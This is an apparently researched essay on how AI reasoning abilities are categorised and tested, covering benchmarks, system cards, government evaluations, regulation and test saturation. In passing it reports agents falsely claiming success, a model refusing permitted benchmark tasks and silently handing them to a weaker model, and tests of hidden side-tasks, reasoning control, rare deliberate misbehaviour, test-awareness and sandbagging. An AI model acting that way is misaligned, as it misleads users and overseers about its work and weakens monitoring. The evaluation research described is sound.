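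HELM's first version had 16 core scenarios, chosen for their importance to society, their coverage and their cost. The team tried to measure seven things in each, including accuracy, calibration and robustness to typing errors. Before HELM, developers picked their own tests, and Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no test in common. On average, models had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The team raised this to 96% across 30 models.

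A map like this can only show gaps along its own dimensions. HELM's has no dimension for the kind of inference a task requires, so someone could fill in every square without noticing that no question called for abduction. HELM partly made up for this with 26 narrower tests, some of which isolate particular skills, including reasoning. It started from the ways people use models, but still had to borrow some categories from a list of abilities.

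### Profiling a model for one application

A company that knows its application can build much more specific tests. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, October 2026) describes one way to do this. The team, at the software firm EPAM Systems, built small but complete versions of three products: a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, an agent that handles support requests, and an agent that converts database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They then had each model do the job inside each product.

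Their method has eight steps. The team defines the application, its data and its measurements, packages it so that the testing system can run it, and fixes the plan in advance. After running the models, the team looks for faults in the test before attributing failures to the model. It compares only results from the same conditions, chooses a model, and publishes a profile that it keeps checking for changes. The profile lists anything unmeasured as missing, rather than filling the gap with a zero or an average.

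The three products yielded ten capabilities, hardly any of which would appear on a psychologist's list. One is choosing the right software tool. Another is "action honesty", or whether an agent claims success when it has changed nothing. In runs where agents had changed nothing, they claimed success 0% to 55% of the time, depending on the conditions. Action honesty is closer to a propensity than a capability, but a buyer would want to know about it. In the database work, the team checked 216 converted units against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct.

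Grynets and colleagues also found that results from one application may not carry over to another. Rewriting the instructions for sorting users' requests raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in a second and made no difference in a third. Some of their comparisons used small samples or single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results are still decent evidence for testing a model in the setting where it will be used.

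### Tomorrow's uses

A list based on how people use models today will miss future uses. Prunty and colleagues criticize studies that estimate which jobs AI will affect from records of current use, because each new model changes what people do with AI. HELM's creators, for example, acknowledged that its first version did not cover copywriting or the interaction between people and models. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month HELM came out, and both soon became everyday uses.

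HELM does at least name those gaps, and it is designed to grow. In the EPAM method, a new application goes back to the first step and brings its own data and measurements. Adding tests later is enough for a company choosing a model for its own product, because the company decides when to add a use and can test before it does. It works less well for a developer releasing a model to the public, because customers will add new uses themselves.

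### What each question demands

If nobody can list future tasks, testers can try to describe tasks in terms that would also fit unforeseen ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) did this in the final version of their paper on general scales, published in *Nature*. They rated every test question on 18 scales, from 0 (not required at all) to 5 or more.

Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each question also has a score for how hard it is to guess the answer, which is 75% for a question with four options.

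Each scale has a written guide that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. A typical word problem from GSM8K gets 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for induction. The Sally–Anne test might get 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

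A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. The researchers find it by plotting success against level, using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. The formula from educational testing in the first section works the same way. In most such testing, though, a question's difficulty depends on how other test-takers did, so scores can shift when new models arrive. Here the written guide determines the difficulty, so one model's score doesn't depend on any other model.

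This can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the OlymMATH benchmark, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, although all four supposedly test reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, far above the level GSM8K requires and close to the level the hard OlymMATH questions require. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH questions but much more scientific knowledge, and the model lost marks because it lacked that knowledge.

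The ratings also show what a benchmark leaves out. Zhou and colleagues examined three benchmarks of reasoning about the timing of events. They expected the questions to place high and varied demands on quantitative and logical reasoning, but only the demand for everyday knowledge was both reasonably high and reasonably varied. A good score on those benchmarks may therefore reflect a model's knowledge more than its reasoning.

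### How well the ratings predict

The strongest argument for the scales is that they predict success on questions a model has not yet tried. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate the chance of a right answer from the ratings alone. The program's score is the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, with both picked at random, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

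The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the program had never seen, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. A model's average score can't predict which questions it will get right, because it gives every question the same chance. The scales also did better than classifying questions by subject area or by level of learning.

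A score of 0.75 is useful but leaves many mistakes, so it would not justify releasing a model for a new kind of work without trying it on that work first. It is also unclear how many of the scales are necessary. The 2025 preprint reported that six of them predicted about as well as the full set, while the *Nature* version says that no smaller set comes close in predictive or explanatory power. These claims are hard to reconcile, so good prediction is a weak argument for keeping any particular category.

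Separate researchers have also found the ratings useful for picking small but varied samples of questions. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to choose 0.25% of the questions on a large public leaderboard, and estimated a model's full score from them with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This is easier than predicting results on a new benchmark, because the sample is part of the full set.

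One objection is that the scales still depend on human psychology. The researchers built them from an earlier list of 14 capabilities, which drew on the study of people and animals as well as AI. The levels describe how hard a task is for a person, but a machine may do it another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised skills while a model may succeed by matching patterns. They accept that nobody can settle this from the ratings and that it will take evidence from real work.

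Zhou and colleagues can reply that the predictions would fail if the ratings were unrelated to what is hard for models. That seems right for the models they tested. But the best of these, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the battery contained very few good questions at level 5 or above. Current models would presumably make even fewer errors to predict, so the scales now need harder questions more than new categories.

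### Matching models to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used the same idea to ask which work a company should give to which model. They drew up their own list of 18 capabilities, covering memory, control of one's own thinking, objects and space, and social life. They collected questions from 22 existing benchmarks. When choosing how many to take from each, they mostly followed the benchmarks' existing mix of difficulty, but gave more weight to rare, demanding questions.

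GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every question. Their ratings hardly agreed on two capabilities, attention and remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. They also removed 41 questions with invalid ratings, which left 19,535. The remaining 16 capabilities were hard to separate because a question that was demanding in one way was usually demanding in several others, so the researchers merged them into eight groups.

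A list of 18 abilities was reduced to eight groups before any model was tested. This shows that existing benchmarks could not measure all 18 separately, though it doesn't prove that people or machines have only eight such abilities. The benchmarks were also rather easy, as no question reached level 5 in any of the eight groups.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and divided 100 points among the five capabilities each activity needed most. The researchers then scored each model on each activity by averaging its capability scores, weighted by the employees' points. On a logarithmic scale, the six models averaged about 4.0 for language and 2.0 for planning. A model with those scores would get 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.2 on an activity that depended 60% on language and 40%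 on planning.

The ranking of the models hardly changed from one activity to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. Employees had given high marks to planning, knowledge, memory and language for nearly every activity, so a model that was well ahead on planning was ahead almost everywhere. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved up to the top of the middle group.

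A company choosing among these six models would therefore have gained little from matching their profiles to jobs rather than picking the best model overall. The profiles are more useful for deciding which work to give a model, since all six were much stronger on knowledge, language and social understanding than on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions. None of the six is a leading model now, and the scores compare models but don't give the probability that one will do a job properly. The researchers tested their statistics on 20 simulated models with known abilities, not on real work.

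Asking people what their work requires may also leave gaps in the list. In the survey, employees seldom chose metacognition or spatial reasoning. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people overlook abilities they use without noticing, which seems very plausible. Few office workers would say that their job depends on knowing when they don't know something, though they would soon notice if a colleague lacked this ability.

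### One assistant, three lists

Suppose the company lists its categories in each of the three ways. For the list of uses, it names six jobs: arranging meetings, checking invoices, applying the expenses policy, explaining a fall in sales, answering complaints and correcting pupils' fractions. The second list follows the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the third follows the scales of Zhou and colleagues.

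| Category | Human abilities | The assistant's uses | Demand scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | Yes, 2 points | Yes, expenses policy | Yes |
| Induction | Yes, 4 points | Dropped | Yes, combined with analogy |
| Abduction | No heading | Yes, fall in sales | No scale |
| Analogy | No heading | Dropped | Yes, combined with induction |
| Mathematics | Yes, 10 points | Yes, invoices and fractions | Yes |
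| Time | Only within common sense | Yes, meetings | No scale |
| Space | Within vision and working memory | Dropped | Yes, combined with everyday physics |
| Cause and effect | Only within common sense | Yes, fall in sales | No scale |
| Everyday physics | Within common sense and vision | Dropped | Yes, combined with space |
| Other minds | Yes, 2 points | Yes, complaints and pupils' mistakes | Yes |
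| Planning | Yes, 1 point | Yes, meetings | No scale |
| Own limits | Partly, as not inventing facts | Only if testers measure calibration on every job | Yes |

Only deduction, mathematics and reasoning about other minds have a clear place in all three lists. It is perhaps most surprising that time does not, given how much office work involves dates and deadlines. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, but count the answer as general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues can rate a question about a night shift for its arithmetic and logic, but testers couldn't tell from a low score that the model had trouble with shifts that cross midnight.

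The lack of a scale is a limitation of this particular set, not of rating questions by their demands. Prunty and colleagues took the same approach, and their list includes planning and causal reasoning. Two teams can use the same approach and still disagree about what to list, as the two teams that borrowed from CHC did.

For this assistant, the testers should start with the list of uses, since it is closest to what the company will promise its customers. They should then rate the demands of each question they have collected and look for any demand rated zero on every question. They would probably find that no question requires spatial reasoning, even though pupils also do geometry. Finally, they can go through the list of human abilities and write down a reason for each one they leave out. "The product has no microphone" is a good reason for omitting hearing. They would struggle to justify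 omitting induction, because customers will eventually ask the assistant to forecast next month's sales.

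## What do developers and governments test before release?

Developers choose most of their tests either to show customers what a new model can do or to find out whether it could help cause serious harm. Neither purpose leads them to work through a list of kinds of reasoning, so the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 contain a lot of evidence about software engineering and hardly any about, say, reasoning about cause and effect.

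### Tests that look like jobs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's leading public model, reports 14 benchmarks. Most of their labels name a kind of work, such as coding, business workflows, scientific research, cybersecurity or protein design. Only the label for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, contains the word "reasoning". Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools.

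OpenAI and Google describe their models in similar ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings for professional outputs, computer use, coding workflows and cybersecurity. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Google's model as one for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence.

Testing a model on whole jobs suits a customer who wants one of those jobs done, but it is less useful for tracing a failure to its cause. FrontierSWE v2, for example, consists of 34 engineering and research tasks, such as translating a physics program from one programming language to another, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each. These tasks require planning, deduction and good guesses about what is causing a bug. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, and nobody could tell from that number which of those abilities was too weak.

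Developers also cite individual achievements as evidence of reasoning ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such results are more convincing evidence than any benchmark score that a model can reason at that level. But these are the developer's best examples, and they do not show how often a model succeeds.

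Comparisons between companies have gaps too. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted a Claude model in first place on 13 of the 15 score lines in Anthropic's launch table, which covers 14 benchmarks. But Anthropic chose the benchmarks, and seven of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, each company used its own tasks.

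The settings differ as well. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. Franzen notes that running Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task at the "High" setting and $44.70 at the maximum, which scored lower than the second-highest setting.

### Twelve kinds of reasoning, and the tests for each

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests run on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The table compares the tests in that document and on the Fable 5.2 page with the twelve candidate categories. It also includes the five tests at the top of OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Neither company sorts its tests this way, so some of the matches are debatable.

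| Category | Closest tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Closest among OpenAI's five headline tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | ArXivMath | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Deduction | Only inside mathematics and coding | Only inside mathematics and coding |
| Induction | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Abduction | Only inside coding and science | ARC-AGI-3, mixed with other abilities |
| Analogy | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, mixed with induction | None |
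| Space | ARC-AGI-1 and 2; RoboDojo Sim | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Everyday physics | RoboDojo Sim, a robotics simulation | None |
| Planning | FrontierSWE v2; AutomationBench | ARC-AGI-3; AutomationBench |
| Other minds | A test of influence campaigns, under safety | None |
| Own limits | Factual questions that the model may decline, under alignment | None |
| Time | **None** | **None** |
| Cause and effect | **None** | **None** |

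Mathematics is the only kind of reasoning that has its own test in both columns. Neither column has a separate test for reasoning about time or about cause and effect. This is not evidence that the models are bad at them, since a model could hardly spend 20 hours on an engineering task without keeping track of the order of events and working out why things break. But the company with the office assistant wants to know how often a model gets a night shift wrong, and these documents don't give that number.

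Two of the abilities are easy to miss because Anthropic reports them outside the chapter on capabilities. One is a model's knowledge of its own limits. Without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. A tester who counted only right answers would have recorded an improvement, but the net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error.

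### Two versions of the same model

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is for everyone and has safeguards that block or redirect many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Tests of Mythos therefore give a better measure of what the model can do, while tests of Fable better reflect what the public gets.

Safeguards can affect scores on tests that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so either the safeguards or chance must explain the gap. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation.

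Outside testers ran into this problem with the earlier Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, people running the Agents' Last Exam benchmark found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It treated science questions as risky and handed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The response did not mention the switch, which appeared only in a separate log. The testers sensibly reported one comparison for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and another that included the shared tasks.

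### Abilities that matter because they are dangerous

Developers choose their other tests by working backwards from a harm. They ask what stops people from causing it now, which ability would remove that obstacle, and how to test a model for that ability. They then set the level of ability at which the model needs stronger protection. A reasoning ability can therefore be worth testing even if no customer wants it.

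Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

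The tests behind such a judgement can be much more elaborate than a benchmark. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

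The model's weaknesses in that exercise were mostly in its reasoning. It cited research that had little to do with the problem, overestimated how new a small variation was, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered. A multiple-choice biology test would probably have missed all of these weaknesses, because it would have given the model credit for what it knew.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what score would have crossed it. This complaint seems fair, because Anthropic states the threshold in words while the exercise produces numbers, so somebody has to decide which scores meet it, and people can disagree about that. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should already have triggered a threshold for AI research, and cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that AI speeds up the company's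 research and development by about 1.9 times.

Some of the abilities tested in the September system card have little commercial value. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a hidden task alongside its official one, whether it could control what it writes in its reasoning, and whether it could deliberately take an action at a very low rate. The last ability matters because a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without a lapse. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at hidden tasks and at controlling its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

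The other two companies start from similar harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes a check on whether the model underperformed on purpose.

Selection by risk covers only listed harms, and the lists consist of catastrophes. They would leave out an assistant's mistake about when a patient should take the next dose, because such mistakes hurt people one at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic both test health advice separately, but that testing does not follow from a list of catastrophic risks. Selection by risk can therefore justify testing an ability, but it is a poor reason for leaving one out.

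### What government institutes test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025). The capability tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, science and general knowledge, and mathematical reasoning. CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack the models or bypass their safety training. DeepSeek had already released its models, so the evaluation could not inform the decision to release them.

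The UK's AI Security Institute often gets access to models before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of testing and covered chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, autonomy, the strength of safeguards, and other subjects. None of those subjects is a kind of reasoning, although a model needs to plan in order to act autonomously for long.

More recently, the institute has also tested how models behave and how easy they are to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the institute's work under alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends, and monitorability, meaning whether someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. These results are harder to interpret when a model identifies its situation as a possible test.

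CAISI gave one of the twelve categories, mathematics, its own heading, and the British report had no heading for any of them. These choices suit each institute's purpose. CAISI wanted to compare two countries' models, and well-known benchmarks are convenient for that because so many models have already been tested on them. The British institute is mainly concerned with security. Neither institute was trying to find out whether a model was ready for office work.

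NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, like the International Network's, is that evaluators should start from their purpose. It includes no standard list of abilities to test, so a company that follows it still has to decide whether to test temporal reasoning.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers abilities more extensively than the other main rules for advanced models. An appendix to its safety and security chapter lists capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. The table groups most of them by how far they count as reasoning.

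| Capabilities in the EU Code | Are they forms of reasoning? |
| --- | --- |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising | Yes, mostly planning and induction |
| Reasoning about itself and its surroundings, including whether it is in a test | Yes, close to knowledge of one's own limits |
| Learning new tasks | Partly, since it requires induction |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Partly, since they require reasoning about other minds |
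| Automating AI research | Partly, since research uses nearly every kind of reasoning |
| Offensive hacking; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No, these are areas of expertise in which reasoning helps |
| Acting autonomously; evading oversight; copying or improving itself | No, these are things a model might do by reasoning |
| Using tools; handling several kinds of input, such as images; controlling physical systems | No |

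Only the first two rows are plainly kinds of reasoning. The list has no separate entries for deduction or for reasoning about time, space, or cause and effect. It is meant to help identify risks, and a company that signs the Code does not have to run a benchmark for every entry. The company must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and weapons of those four types.

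California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it does not name any reasoning abilities to test. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain specified ways, such as through expert-level help with a weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published safety framework and leaves the choice of reasoning tests to the developer.

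Anthropic has written one compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU Code. One framework can cover both because the rules mostly require a developer to explain and follow its own procedure. The company with the office assistant could comply with every rule that applies to it without testing whether the model can tell the time.

### How quickly a test wears out

Testers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models. The clearest example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4's research-level problems rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the test. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

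Scores on tests of scientific and office work are also rising quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. They scored 24.7%, 52.6% and 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of 70 tasks from real research, and 17.1%, 31.4% and 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. If a company takes a year to design a set of tests, half of them may be out of date when the set is ready.

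When a model scores near the top of a test, its remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 theoretical physics problems in CritPt because the wording was ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped. It also left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because even the original program failed too many of the hidden checks. Without such corrections, a model can appear to stop improving when the only questions it still gets wrong are flawed.

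Testers usually respond by writing harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on the hard part of a second version of CritPt. The firm is also adding harder tasks to its new robotics test, on which GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Fable 5.2 scored 79, 78 and 75.

Another answer is to keep replacing the questions, but the new ones have to be more recent than the model's training data. ArXivMath takes new problems each month from the summaries of recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 solved 91.3% of the 49 problems from June 2026 without tools. June was the last month in its training data, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model had seen some of the papers.

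An old test is still useful for catching a regression, the loss of an ability that an earlier model had. If last year's assistant got 196 of the 200 temporal questions right and the new one gets 180, the fall from 98% to 90% is too large to put down to luck, and someone should find the cause before release. A fall to 194 would mean very little. The same caution applies to the one-point drop on ARC-AGI-1, from 98.5% for Fable 5 to 97.5% for Fable 5.1.

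Testers have to keep running the same questions to catch regressions. When Anthropic moved to a new version of CursorBench, a coding test, it warned that the scores were not comparable with those in its earlier system cards. Running both versions for a while would solve this, and an automated test takes little effort to repeat.

A drop in score also needs an explanation before anyone calls it a lost ability. On the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, which was far from saturated, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, down from Fable 5's 53.5%. Anthropic found that at high effort the newer model sometimes made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and the test counts these as failures. Its rate of correct solutions kept rising with effort. The model had become more likely to make unrequested changes, a change in propensity that some customers would mind.

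Saturation is a bigger problem in a test for danger. A low score after thorough elicitation offers some reassurance. Once every model scores well, that reassurance is gone, but the high scores still don't prove that the danger is real. Anthropic ran into this with its test of influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the test appeared to be saturated, and the model was trying to influence simulated people. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. A harder version with the same simulated people would fix the saturation but still not show whether the model can change a real person's mind.

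## Why test an ability the model does not need?

None of the office assistant's six planned jobs consists of counting objects or picturing a shape from behind, and no customer has asked for either. There can still be good reasons to test such abilities, but they depend on which of three things people mean by "not needed".

### What "not needed" can mean

Sometimes "does not need" means that the ability is not itself a form of reasoning. Arkoudas (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* that counting is "not necessarily a reasoning activity", though any generally capable reasoner must be able to do it. This applies to counting particular things, such as the coins in a pocket or the lines in a file. Counting the timetables that satisfy a set of rules does require reasoning.

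The phrase can also mean that a particular product doesn't use the ability, the way a text-only assistant doesn't use hearing. This depends entirely on what the company sells, so it can change with the next version.

Saying that a model does not need an ability can also mean that the model could be generally intelligent without it. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not have to perceive every kind of input to behave intelligently, although each extra kind will probably help. Touch, smell and a sense of temperature, for example, could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking.

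Testers who confuse these meanings can leave out an important ability. For example, they might not test counting because it may not be reasoning, even though an assistant that miscounts the signatures on a contract could approve one it should reject.

### Twenty-one problems for GPT-4

Arkoudas tested GPT-4, then apparently the most capable language model, on 21 simple problems. Most were new, and the rest were known puzzles that Arkoudas had altered to make them harder to recognise. Arkoudas read the model's explanations closely and often questioned it about them instead of calculating a score, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

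GPT-4 solved none of the 21 reasoning problems, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". It multiplied 1,405 by 1,421 and got 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. In one problem, a woman had a normal pulse at 9 am and died at 11 pm, and GPT-4's answer was that nobody could be certain whether she was alive at noon.

Like Borji's collection, these answers show how a model can go wrong but not how often. One person's choice of 21 problems also can't settle whether a model can reason at all. The results are out of date, since leading models now solve open problems in mathematics. There are still four arguments for including such simple items in a test battery. The ability they test may be a sign of a more general one, or it may be part of harder tasks. A failure may show that the model succeeds elsewhere by a shortcut. Users may also come to need the ability.

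### A sign of something more general

The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests to a general factor, which he called g. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he concluded from this that any test, even "the most ridiculous 'stunts'", will measure g as well as any other, provided that it correlates with g equally strongly. He called this the "theorem of the indifference of the indicator".

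Spearman and his collaborators gave eleven tests to 114 children aged about 12 or 13. Remembering a short story and completing analogies each correlated with g at 0.79, and drawing inferences correlated at 0.74. A tester who wanted to estimate g could therefore have used the memory test, even if they didn't care whether children remember stories.

The proviso rules out many tests, though. In another study that Spearman cites, telling apart slightly different metronome rates correlated with g at only 0.32, compared with 0.71 for naming opposites. This means g accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores on the metronome test and about 50% on the opposites test.

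Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink in more able groups. Sentence completion correlated with g at 0.88 among schoolchildren but 0.53 among university students. He thought that extra g might bring diminishing returns, much as extra coal adds less and less to a ship's speed. But he admitted that universities had already turned away weaker candidates, which would lower the correlations anyway. Either explanation suggests that an easy test would be a poor way to rank leading models, because they all have high and fairly similar ability.

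There is a little evidence of this kind about language models. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models a set of narrow tests. They compared how each test ranked the models with the rankings from two large question-and-answer benchmarks and from a set of conversational games such as Taboo. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both. Working memory correlated significantly only with the games, so a tester who looked only at the benchmarks might have dropped it as irrelevant. The researchers call the analysis speculative because they had no good cognitive tests designed for language models. Eight models is also a very small sample.

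A test can also correlate with many others without any general ability behind them. *A Gaggle of g's*, an article on Spearman's dispute with the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, describes dice experiments Thomson used to argue this. If there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

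If Thomson was right, an indicator is easy to spoil. A developer could train a model on the 50 skills that a counting test uses and leave the other 50 as they were. The counting score would rise but would no longer predict much about other abilities. Testers who use an ability only as an indicator should measure the correlation on current models and keep the items secret, whether or not models' scores share a general factor, which the next section discusses.

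### A part of harder tasks

A simpler reason to test counting is that some harder tasks require it. In one of Arkoudas's problems, a statement, p, had 27 negation signs in front of it. Two negations cancel out, so an odd number leaves p negated and an even number leaves it as it was. GPT-4 counted 28 signs and concluded that p was not negated. It applied the rule correctly but got the wrong answer because it had miscounted.

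Small errors also accumulate. Suppose checking a month's accounts takes ten separate counts, and one wrong count makes the result wrong. A model that gets each count right 98% of the time will finish without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 90% per count, this falls to about 35%. The calculation assumes the errors are independent and the model doesn't check its own work.

The component argument also implies that test questions should be as hard as the tasks. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 20 items. The version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) counted 78% of the lists correctly, the 4-billion version 96% and the 9-billion version 100%. Counting to 20 is therefore now a useful test only for the smallest models.

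Models can still fail on longer lists. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a frontier model that counted lists of up to 317 items exactly, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly on longer ones. A customer with 50 invoices would never notice this limit, but one with 400 would get a wrong total that the model's good record on shorter lists did not predict.

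### A sign of a shortcut

Arkoudas's own argument for simple items was that failing them casts doubt on a model's successes elsewhere. If a person kept making GPT-4's mistakes, Arkoudas would conclude that the person could not reason. Impressive answers to other questions would not change that conclusion, because memorisation or cheating could explain them.

If a model lacks a simple ability that underlies an impressive one, its impressive results seem likely to come from memorisation. A model that solves timetabling puzzles but can't identify which of two meetings comes first was probably trained on those puzzles. The inference is much weaker when the two abilities have little to do with each other. Good lawyers sometimes miscount, but we don't conclude that they memorised the law without understanding it.

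Shortcuts can also show up within a single ability. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4 how often a word appeared in a list made up of two repeated words. They tested 500 lists for each combination of task version and list length.

| Version of the task | Lists of 10 | Lists of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count "mango" among "peach", question before the list | 89.0% | 48.2% |
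| The same, list before the question | 96.6% | 76.2% |
| Count "airedale" among "aspidistra", question first | 91.2% | 29.6% |
| Count "mango" when it fills about 70% of the list, question first | 70.2% | 30.8% |

Someone who can count mangoes can count airedales, but GPT-4's counting depended on the words, their proportions and the order of the prompt. Ball and colleagues warn that people's intuitions about which changes "make no difference" are unreliable for language models. The scores are two years old, but the warning still applies to anyone who tests an ability with a single form of question.

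### Uses nobody has thought of yet

An ability that looks useless today may matter when customers find new uses for the assistant. That possibility alone would justify testing everything, so testers also have to consider how likely a new use is and how much harm a failure would do. By that standard, the tutor needs a test of spatial reasoning, because pupils also do geometry.

### What one easy question can show

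A small calculation shows how much testers can learn from an easy item. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that a model is robust, meaning that its good results will hold up when the wording and details change, and a 40% chance that it is brittle. They ask it one easy counting question, which a robust model gets right 98% of the time and a brittle one 70% of the time. All these numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 such models:

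| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 588 | 12 | 600 |
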